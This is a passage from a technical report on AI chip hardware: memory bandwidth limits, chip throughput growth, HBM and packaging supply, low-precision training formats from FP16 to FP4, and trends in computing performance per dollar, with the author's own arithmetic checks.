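Larger memory also reduces the number of chips needed to hold a model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B's parameters alone take up 810 GB, which requires eleven H100s but only three B300s (own arithmetic). Training needs several times more memory because it also stores intermediate results and the data used to adjust the parameters.

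### When memory leaves the processor idle

Dividing a chip's peak throughput by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do per byte fetched to stay fully busy. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio is 29 operations per byte on the P100, 139 on the V100, 153 on the A100, 295 on the H100 and 281 on the B200 (own arithmetic). If a calculation does fewer, the processor spends part of its time waiting for data.

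For matrix multiplication, the answer depends on size. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, and at two bytes per number that means moving 6n² bytes. This gives

**operations per byte = 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3**

so larger matrices allow the chip to do more work with each byte.

Multiplying two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns, takes 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 at its peak could do in 1.1 milliseconds. Matrices of this size are typical of layers in large language models. Moving the 403 million bytes of inputs and output takes about 0.12 milliseconds, and the chip can fetch the next data while it is still working on the last, so memory doesn't slow the calculation. The multiplication does about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times as many as the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic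 units busy.

With 256 rows and columns, the multiplication does only 85 operations per byte. The H100 needs 0.034 microseconds for the arithmetic but 0.117 to move the data, so it cannot exceed 29% of its peak. A V100 could reach 61%, and on a P100 memory would impose no limit at all. The H100 still finishes sooner than the V100, but it is only 3.7 times as fast, the same as the increase in memory bandwidth, although its peak throughput is almost eight times as high. (All figures in these two examples are own arithmetic.)

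These examples assume that all the data starts in HBM and that the chip moves each number only once. If a small matrix is already in the chip's own fast memory, the chip can avoid most of the delay. Very large matrices don't fit there, so the chip has to read parts of them more than once. The break-even size is therefore rough, but it has grown from about 90 rows and columns for the P100 to 420 for the V100 and 890 for the H100 (own arithmetic).

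Training mostly stays on the favourable side of this limit because developers process thousands of tokens together. Splitting a layer across chips brings it closer to the limit. If eight chips each took an eighth of the columns in the larger example, each would do about 820 operations per byte, still enough to keep an H100 busy (own arithmetic). The small steps between multiplications do far fewer operations per byte. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers, for example, takes one operation for every six bytes moved, so tensor cores don't speed it up. Programmers therefore try to combine several such steps while the data is still on the chip.

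Running a finished model can use a chip much less efficiently than training it. A language model normally writes one token at a time, so when it serves a single user, each layer multiplies a matrix by a single vector. The chip then does about one operation for each byte of parameters it reads, which limits an H100 to 0.3% of its peak speed (own arithmetic). Serving many users together helps, but according to Epoch AI, memory bandwidth still often limits running models more than computing speed does.

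Without HBM, memory bandwidth would have limited training too. An H100 with the bandwidth of Nvidia's best GDDR-based datacenter GPU of early 2016 would need about 3,000 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy, more than even the 8,192-row example provides (own arithmetic).

### How fast chips improved

Epoch AI's main early study of the subject, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), covers 47 accelerators that researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023, along with 1,948 other GPUs. It found that FP32 throughput had doubled every 2.3 years (90% interval 2.1 to 2.6), while memory capacity and bandwidth had each doubled only about every four years. Engineers call this widening gap between processor and memory performance the memory wall.

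In the 2023 study, accelerators were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores as in ordinary FP32, and the H100 was about 15 times as fast. At the FP32 growth rate, an eightfold gain would take almost seven years (own arithmetic). Epoch AI had 16-bit tensor figures for only eight accelerators, too few to estimate a growth rate for tensor-core performance.

In a later update, Epoch AI put growth in 16-bit throughput at 36% a year, which also means a doubling every 2.3 years. In another update, it raised its estimate of the average speed advantage of 16-bit tensor arithmetic over FP32 to about 11-fold. It credited tensor cores and shorter formats with about half of the performance improvement since they were introduced. It also described the H100 as 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as in FP32, but the figures in the update's own table give a factor of 30. The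 higher number probably includes the doubling that Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find much faster growth. They studied 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and estimate that 16-bit throughput rose 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. FP32 throughput doubled every 1.67 years. Memory bandwidth grew only 23% a year, close to the growth in memory size. When they count only the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit throughput grew 69% a year and bandwidth 30%.

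Epoch AI's later work keeps tensor cores separate from general-purpose cores and covers about 170 devices from many companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such a broad sample gives too much weight to seldom-used hardware, so they study only Nvidia's datacenter GPUs. They use tensor-core figures for every GPU that has tensor cores, and FP32 figures for GPUs released before Nvidia supported 16-bit arithmetic in hardware. Their growth rate therefore includes the jumps from 32 to 16 bits and from general-purpose cores to tensor cores, while Epoch AI's 16-bit rate mostly leaves out the second jump.

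The higher rate is more relevant to explaining how much faster the chips used in large training runs became, but it is a less reliable guide to the future because a GPU can gain tensor cores only once. In the table, dense 16-bit throughput rose 20-fold in just over eight years from the V100 to the B300, both of which have tensor cores. That is about 44% a year (own arithmetic), which is above Epoch AI's rate but well below the one Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

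A forecaster in 2018 who started with the V100's FP32 speed and assumed a doubling every 2.3 years would have predicted about 180 TFLOP/s by August 2025, one-fourteenth of the B300's 16-bit peak. Starting with the V100's tensor-core speed would have given about 1,500 TFLOP/s, which is too low by a factor of only 1.7 (all own arithmetic). Most of the error in the first forecast would have come from overlooking the tensor cores, which the V100 already had.

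Even so, a 14-fold improvement at unchanged chip prices would have delayed Carey's date by only a little over a year at the growth in compute he assumed (own arithmetic).

Memory bandwidth fell behind compute throughput, a problem known as the memory wall, mainly in two steps. The number of operations a chip must do per byte of memory traffic to stay fully used rose almost fivefold from the P100 to the V100, when Nvidia added tensor cores, and nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100. It fell slightly from the H100 to the B200 because HBM bandwidth grew a little faster than throughput.

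All these studies use peak figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that Nvidia calculates its peaks at a clock speed that a GPU can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its power limit and has to slow down. The growth rates can still be useful if the gap between peak and actual speed stays roughly constant, but they don't measure how quickly training sped up.

### The parts that limited supply

As chips came to rely on HBM, their supply depended on memory and packaging as well as on the factories that made processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic dies, the silicon that does the computing. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

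These shares alone don't prove a shortage. Manufacturers make HBM and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI, so the largest AI chip designers would probably buy most of the supply even if there were plenty. Their share of HBM also rose partly because US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, who had bought large amounts in 2024. The shares are also estimates, since Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from company revenues and estimate what each chip contained.

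According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. It eased as TSMC added capacity, and HBM then became the main bottleneck. All three major HBM suppliers have since effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that the memory shortage caused HBM prices to jump in early 2026 and expects the shortage to last through 2027.

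Memory now makes up most of what these designers spend on chip components. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for logic dies, which contain the tensor cores, stayed at 13% to 14%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase.

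Lohn and Musser expected slower growth partly because the supply of chips was limited. Shortages followed, but production still grew very quickly. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later, almost a fivefold increase (own arithmetic). The combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, much faster than the bandwidth of each chip, so most of that growth must have come from making more chips.

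Logic dies were easier to obtain because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment for existing capacity. Epoch AI expects this to get harder over the next few years, as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of advanced production.

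## How did training move from 32-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers?

In January 2022, when 16-bit numbers were the norm for large models, Lohn and Musser forecast a stall in AI compute. They credited less precise arithmetic with making Nvidia's newest processors two to three times as fast at training as those of 2017. But they thought that cutting precision much further would make models worse, and that the techniques were "quickly reaching practical limitations".

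Developers have since trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters using 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication, and at least one using 4-bit numbers. The practical limits were therefore further off than Lohn and Musser thought. It is less clear how much extra computing this provided, because halving the number of bits has not come close to doubling training speed.

### What the bits do

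A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit records the sign, the exponent bits record a power of two, and the mantissa bits record the digits. The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2². Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, and extra mantissa bits narrow the gaps between them. Engineers name the shortest formats after this split, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

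| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap between 1 and the next number | Nearest value to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 | 3.1415927 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00098 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0078 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.0020 | 0.125 | 3.25 |
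| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 | 3 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The FP4 range comes from NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), and the other ranges come from *the state of fp8 training* (2025), a set of technical notes. The last two columns are our own calculations. FP4 can represent only zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of those numbers.

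### Why shorter numbers cost less

A chip multiplies two mantissas much as people do long multiplication, combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. An FP32 mantissa has 24 binary digits, counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so each multiplication takes 576 one-digit products. FP16 needs 121, BF16 64, E4M3 16 and FP4 4 (own arithmetic). A multiplier for short numbers can therefore be much smaller and use less energy, which lets designers fit more of them on a chip.

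The whole chip saves less than these counts suggest, because it also has to combine the exponents and add the products in a longer format. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles peak throughput. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that peak throughput in FP4 is four times that in BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

Numbers with fewer bits also take up less memory. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B would fill 1,620 GB in FP32, 810 GB in a 16-bit format and 405 GB in FP8 (own arithmetic). At a given speed, a memory connection or a network between chips can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. This was almost as useful as the faster multiplication, because memory bandwidth had fallen behind arithmetic speed.

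### Training in 16 bits

Replacing every FP32 number with an FP16 one often makes training fail. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Paulius Micikevicius and colleagues avoided this by multiplying in FP16, keeping FP32 for the steps where small errors would build up, and scaling up numbers too small for FP16 to hold.

Parameters need the longer format because each training step changes them only slightly. Near 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so if the software adds 0.0001 to a parameter that equals 1, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such steps should raise the parameter to 1.1, but in FP16 it would stay at 1 (own arithmetic). Micikevicius and colleagues therefore kept a master copy of the parameters in FP32. The software adds each change to the master copy, then makes a new FP16 copy for the next round of multiplications.

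Long sums have a similar problem. If a chip adds up 10,000 ones in FP16, one at a time, the total stops growing at 2,048, because above that FP16 can represent only even numbers and 2,049 rounds back to 2,048 (own arithmetic). A layer with 10,000 inputs adds up 10,000 products for each output, so the tensor cores multiply in FP16 but keep the running total in FP32.

The remaining difficulty is that many gradients, the numbers that describe how the error depends on each parameter, are tiny. FP16's smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and any positive number less than half of that rounds to zero. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ therefore becomes zero, and the parameter gets no update from it (the figures in this example are this report's own arithmetic).

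Loss scaling prevents this. Before working backwards through the network, the software multiplies the loss, its measure of the model's error, by a constant such as 1,024, which makes every gradient 1,024 times larger. The gradient in the example becomes 1.024 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 stores as about 1.025 × 10⁻⁵. The software then converts it to FP32 and divides by 1,024, recovering 1.001 × 10⁻⁸, an error of about 0.1%. The constant can't be too large. With a factor of 1,024, any gradient above 64 would exceed FP16's maximum, so software usually adjusts the constant during training.

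Google's BF16 format made loss scaling unnecessary. Google Brain designed it for TPUs a year after Nvidia's V100 came out, according to *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so it can represent a gradient of 10⁻⁸ without loss scaling. It has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16, but losing precision harms training less than losing range, and BF16 became the usual format for large language models.

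### Scaling in blocks: DeepSeek-V3 and FP8

Nvidia's H100 brought FP8 to training hardware in 2022. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius et al., 2022) proposed two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2. Training usually used E4M3 for the forward pass through the network and E5M2, which has more range, for the gradients.

One scaling constant for the whole network no longer works in 8 bits. As *the state of fp8 training* explains, FP8 has enough range for any one set of activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) or gradients, but not for all of them together. Software therefore gave each tensor (an array of numbers) its own scale. Just before a multiplication, it rescaled the tensor so that its largest value was close to the largest FP8 could hold.

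When a whole tensor shares one scale, a single outlier can still cause small values to round to zero. Suppose most values are below 0.001 but one is 100. To keep 100 within E4M3's limit of 448, the software can multiply the tensor by at most 4.48. A value of 0.0002 then becomes 0.0009, which rounds to zero. If the software instead scales a smaller block with no value above 0.001, it can multiply by 448,000. The same 0.0002 becomes 89.6 and rounds to 88, which is within 2% of the original value when scaled back (all own arithmetic).

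The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used this approach to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. It gave a separate scale to each block of 128 by 128 parameters and to each run of 128 activations or gradients. It used FP8 for all three matrix multiplications that each layer needs during training. It kept BF16 or FP32 for the attention operations (which relate tokens to one another), the normalisation steps, the first and last parts of the network, and the master parameters. "FP8 training" therefore means that most of the multiplication is in FP8.

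DeepSeek also found that its Nvidia GPUs kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. It worked around this by moving the partial sums to ordinary FP32 arithmetic after every 128 products. DeepSeek tested the whole method on two smaller models and reported that their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training.

### How 4-bit training works

With so few values available, 4-bit training needs even smaller blocks. In MXFP4, an industry-standard format, 32 numbers share a scale, which must be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 6.5, dividing by 1 leaves it above FP4's maximum of 6, so the software has to divide by 2. The result, 3.25, rounds to 3, so the block doesn't use the values 4 and 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and stores each scale in FP8, so it can divide by about 1.1 and use the full range. It also adds one FP32 scale for the whole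 tensor. Including the block scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25 (own arithmetic).

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compared two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with each. Loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

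A better format was not enough by itself. When NVIDIA's researchers put every layer into FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. They recommend keeping about 15% of the layers in higher precision, mostly those near the end of the network, and add three other measures:

- They round gradients at random, in proportion to distance. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 the rest of the time, so its average is still 2.2. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and the error would accumulate.
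- In one of the three multiplications, they apply a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a block to spread out any outlier. If one of 16 numbers is 16 and the others are zero, all 16 become 4 or −4 (own arithmetic).
- They scale parameters in square blocks. Training reads the parameters by row in the forward pass and by column in the backward pass, and with square blocks it gets the same rounded values both ways.

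In the main test, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and once in FP8. The loss in NVFP4 was less than 1% higher than in FP8 for most of the run, but the gap grew to just over 1.5% near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. In coding, the NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

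### Measured speed and measured loss

Several other groups have compared short formats with BF16. *MOSS* (2025) used OLMo-7B, an open language model, and *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. *Puro-2B* (2026) covers models of five sizes, and NVIDIA tested two 8-billion-parameter designs on B200 GPUs. There is also evidence from production runs. *Apertus* (2025), which covers an open model, describes switching to FP8 partway through training, and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes using NVFP4 for the first three-quarters of training.

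| Source | Format | Parameters | Tokens in that format | Loss compared with BF16 | Speed compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MOSS* | FP8 | 7 billion | Not given | Closely matching | 1.34 times |
| *FP8-Flow-MoE* | FP8 | 16 billion | 200 billion | Nearly indistinguishable | Not given |
| *Puro-2B* | FP8 | Five sizes | 20 per parameter | 0.0031 to 0.0039 higher | Not given |
| *Apertus* | FP8 | 8 billion | 300 billion | 0.01 higher, then a larger rise | 1.26 times |
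| NVIDIA | FP8 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Very close | 1.33 times |
| NVIDIA | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Slightly higher | 1.59 times |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | NVFP4 | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion | No comparison given | About 1.2 times |

None of the speed-ups comes near the peak ratios of 2 for FP8 and at least 4 for NVFP4. NVIDIA's figures suggest why. Suppose a share f of BF16 training time goes on multiplications that a shorter format makes r times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

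**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/r)**

For FP8, r is 2, so a speed-up of 1.33 implies that f is about 49%. For NVFP4, r is 4, and a speed-up of 1.59 also implies 49% (own arithmetic). The agreement is partly luck, since the NVFP4 run also used batches twice as large and kept its last four layers in BF16. But if these multiplications take only about half of the time, even a chip that did them instantly could not quite double training speed.

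The B200's peak throughput rose with each lower-precision format, but its utilization fell from 52% in BF16 to 34% in FP8 and 21% in NVFP4 (own arithmetic). Estimating a 4-bit run's compute from the FP4 peak and a typical utilization of 40% would therefore give about twice the true figure.

The gaps in loss also matter more than they seem, because reducing loss by even 1% takes a lot of extra training. In NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At the same rate, closing the remaining 1.5-point gap between NVFP4 and BF16 would take about 59% more tokens, cancelling the 1.59-fold speed-up (own arithmetic).

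That is probably too pessimistic, because benchmark scores hardly changed and a developer can close most of the gap by switching to BF16 near the end of training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% by adding a correction for outliers, in experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. FP8 seems to raise the loss only slightly. If the loss in *Puro-2B* was at least 2, which is typical for language models, FP8 raised it by less than 0.2%, equivalent to at most about 6% more tokens at the same rate (own arithmetic).

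### When low precision makes training fail

Short tests can miss failures that appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens. The *Apertus* developers turned on FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens and trained without trouble for another 300 billion. Then the loss rose sharply, and they went back to BF16. They later got FP8 to work more reliably by changing where the network normalises its numbers, which reduced the outliers.

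*The state of fp8 training* reports that other researchers had a similar experience. Their FP8 runs became unstable after about 200 billion tokens because SwiGLU layers had gradually begun to produce outliers. Rescaling the output of those layers before rounding it let them train in FP8 for up to 2 trillion tokens.

Anand and Su provide the broadest evidence of instability. They trained nearly a thousand small language models, using between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They used microscaling (MX) formats, the family that includes MXFP8 and MXFP4, for both parameters and activations. Every combination they tried eventually became unstable, especially in larger models that trained for longer.

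They traced much of the problem to the parameters in the normalisation steps, which tend to stay very close to 1. If all 32 parameters in a block are between 0.9 and 0.99, MXFP8's usual power-of-two scale multiplies them by 512, giving values between 461 and 507. These all exceed E4M3's maximum of 448, so each becomes 448, which converts back to 0.875 (own arithmetic), and the differences between the parameters are lost.

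Evidence is mixed on whether choosing the next larger scale solves this. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* cites work that found a benefit from rounding the scales up, but Anand and Su got little improvement in stability from a similar change. Keeping the activations in BF16 did work, as did using the short format only in the forward pass. Both fixes lose some of the speedup. If only the forward pass ran twice as fast, and it accounted for a third of the work, training would be at most 1.2 times as fast (own arithmetic).

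Production methods avoid the worst of this instability by keeping normalisation in higher precision. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models trained stably in MXFP8 with roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP each, about a thousand times the compute of Anand and Su's largest runs (own arithmetic). Instability is a reason to choose carefully which numbers to shorten, but it hasn't stopped developers from using FP8.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues give a more general reason for caution in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). They fitted formulas to more than 465 training runs and found that lower precision acts like having fewer parameters. Training in fewer bits can still be the better use of a fixed budget if the developer makes the model larger to compensate. They estimated that the best precision was around 7 or 8 bits, which would favor FP8 and make 4-bit training a doubtful choice.

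Their largest model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained on almost 400 times as much data (own arithmetic), using block scaling and the other measures meant to limit rounding errors. This shows that 4-bit training can work at that size, but it doesn't refute the formulas, because a 1.5% higher loss is roughly what to expect from a model with somewhat fewer parameters.

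Kumar and colleagues also found that the more data a model has trained on, the more its performance drops if developers shorten its numbers afterwards. One remedy is to let the model adapt to the shorter numbers during training. DeepSeek did this for the models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the last stage of training, it rounded many of the parameters to FP4 and converted them back to FP8 for the multiplications. The finished models needed fewer computing resources to run as a result, but training still ran at FP8 speed.

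### The largest runs that developers have disclosed

The largest disclosed 4-bit training run appears to be that of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B (own arithmetic).

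NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with BF16 by taking the model at three points during training, switching everything to BF16 and continuing for 74 billion tokens. Training a second copy entirely in BF16 would have been very expensive. On average, the loss in NVFP4 was less than 0.4% higher than in these BF16 segments. That is reassuring, but 74 billion tokens is under 0.4% of the full run, so we can't tell from this test how well a model trained in BF16 from the start would have performed.

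The run diverged twice, first after about 8 trillion tokens. To save time, the engineers had been summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, and BF16 lost some very small contributions. Going back to FP32 solved the problem, so long sums still needed higher precision even though most of the multiplication was in 4 bits.

NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that NVFP4 wasn't the cause. But Anand and Su found, in a small artificial model, that switching to full precision late only delayed a failure that an earlier switch would have prevented, so damage from the earlier 4-bit training is still possible. NVIDIA got past the divergence by starting to lower the learning rate (the size of each update) sooner, and it shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

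Larger runs have used 8 bits, though the records are less clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic). *DeepSeek-V4* refers to an "existing FP8 training framework", which implies that the main run used FP8. Meta's Llama 4 announcement in April 2025 described a much larger FP8 run for Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that was still training. If Behemoth used all 30 trillion tokens in Meta's data mixture, the run would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (own arithmetic).

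Meta reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Behemoth in FP8, slightly less than the 400 per H100 it reported for Llama 3.1 405B in BF16. The two models differ greatly in design, so FP8 may still have helped, but achieved throughput did not rise with the doubling in peak throughput.

All of these runs are much smaller than Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and developers of the largest models seldom disclose their number formats. There is little independent evidence about 4-bit training at this size. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

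Compute totals usually count every operation equally, whatever its precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adjusts for precision when comparing the compute needed to run models, counting an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter. Applying the same weights to training would make the growth in compute since FP8 arrived look somewhat slower.

### How long a new format takes to spread

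Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 out of 837 notable models released since 2008. FP16 and BF16 each had some early users within two years, were used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit formats perhaps later.

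Epoch AI used a language model to read technical reports and code, then checked the results against 194 hand-labelled entries and found eight errors. Missing data is a bigger problem, because many of the best-known recent models have no public record of their number format. Epoch AI also found that early adopters of a format tend to be among the largest models of their year. FP8 therefore probably accounts for a larger share of training compute than of models, which may be why NVIDIA could already call it "widely adopted" in 2025.

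Lohn and Musser's pessimism about precision is understandable, because when they were writing, 16-bit training was well established and no chip for training in FP8 was yet on sale. It also made little difference to their forecast. If they had allowed for a 1.6-fold gain from 4-bit training, the date when one run would cost the whole US GDP would have been a little over two months later. With the full fourfold increase in peak throughput, it would have been about seven months later (own arithmetic).

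## How much more computing did a dollar buy?

A faster chip makes training cheaper only if its price rises more slowly than its speed. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more FLOP/s per dollar than the V100, which is right for 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic used to train large models, the A100 offered more than twice the V100's FLOP/s per dollar at the same prices.

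### Reworking the A100 comparison

Lohn and Musser used Google Cloud's hourly rental prices from late 2021, $2.939 for the A100 and $2.48 for the V100. Dividing each chip's peak throughput by its rental price gives two very different answers (own arithmetic).

| Number format | V100 (TFLOP/s) | A100 (TFLOP/s) | V100, per dollar of hourly rent | A100, per dollar of hourly rent | A100 compared with V100 |
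|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 15.7 | 19.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 1.05 times |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 125 | 312 | 50 | 106 | 2.1 times |

The reworked figure fits their estimate that newer chips trained two to three times as fast, or 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training per dollar after allowing for the A100's higher rent (own arithmetic). They attributed that gain to lower-precision number formats, but the V100 and A100 figures in the second row are both for 16-bit numbers, so none of the gain in that row came from lower precision.

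The other evidence for flat prices was weaker. It consisted of a Wikipedia table of the cheapest computing available each year and old price lists from Amazon and Google. Even if the rent for a given GPU stayed the same, a customer could get cheaper computing by moving to a newer one. At Google's prices, moving from the V100 to the A100 halved the cost of a 16-bit operation.

The FP32 comparison affected only the forecast's price trend, because its starting price of $450 per petaFLOP/s-day came from a 16-bit figure for Google's TPU v3. That price was reasonable for 2021. At the speed researchers had measured in real training, computing on an A100 from Google would have cost $433 per petaFLOP/s-day (own arithmetic).

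### The trouble with FP32

FP32 is a reasonable format for comparing prices over time because old and new GPUs both support it. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used it in a 2022 Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 2.7. For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, the doubling time was about 2.1 years, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 3.1 because the sample was small.

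Hobbhahn later wrote that the study was accurate in a narrow sense but might have misled people. He said FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignored tensor cores and shorter number formats. He and Besiroglu had known this when they published. He still thought most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, but he now believed effective computing power was probably improving faster than Moore's law.

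Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still uses FP32 to allow consistent comparisons, and notes that newer GPUs are often faster in less precise formats. It links improvement in this measure to the falling cost of training AI. The direction is right, but FP32 can badly understate how much that cost has fallen.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its 2016 launch, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

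The 200-fold figure is measured in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. One 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't raise its score. An H100, for example, scores almost exactly the same in BF16 (989 × 16) as in FP8 (1,979 × 8).

Lower precision raises the GB300's score by 50%, because its FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak and FP4 numbers are a quarter as long. Epoch AI's figures for the GB300 make sense only if they use the FP4 score (own arithmetic). A developer who trains in 16 or 8 bits doesn't get that gain.

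The next table compares the two chips in four units. Apart from Epoch AI's 200-fold and 37-fold estimates, the figures are this report's own calculations, based on the 5.5-fold price increase and a gap of nine years.

| Unit | GB300's throughput compared with P100's | Throughput per dollar | Average growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 7.5 times | 1.4 times | 4% a year |
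| Dense 16-bit operations | 118 times | 21 times | 41% a year |
| Bit-operations | About 200 times | 37 times | 49% a year |
| Any operation, from FP16 on the P100 to FP4 on the GB300 | 708 times | 129 times | 72% a year |

Judged by FP32 alone, which leaves out tensor cores, Nvidia's datacenter GPUs hardly became better value in nine years.

The last row has the opposite problem, because it treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a claim about rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, for the same reason. They say it mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they find it to be. For training, 16-bit operations are probably the fairest single unit, though counting only these omits the real but smaller gains from FP8.

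### What buyers paid from 2023 to 2025

Launch prices are a rough guide to what computing costs, since buyers may pay a different price or keep buying an older chip. Epoch AI therefore estimates what companies spent on 24 kinds of AI chip in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It divides the total throughput of the chips sold by the total spending, in 2025 dollars. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

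Almost all the improvement came in the second half of the period. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were spending mostly on H100s and similar chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Nvidia charged around $30,000 for an H100 in 2023. At that price, the chip gave only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 (own arithmetic from Epoch AI's table). Lohn and Musser's doubts about prices would have seemed sound to anyone buying chips that year.

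The 49% depends a good deal on method, because the data cover only twelve quarters and include one large jump. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Fitting the same trend to all twelve quarters, but scoring the GB300 by its 16-bit speed instead of its FP4 speed, also gives about 40%. Both 40% figures are our own calculations.

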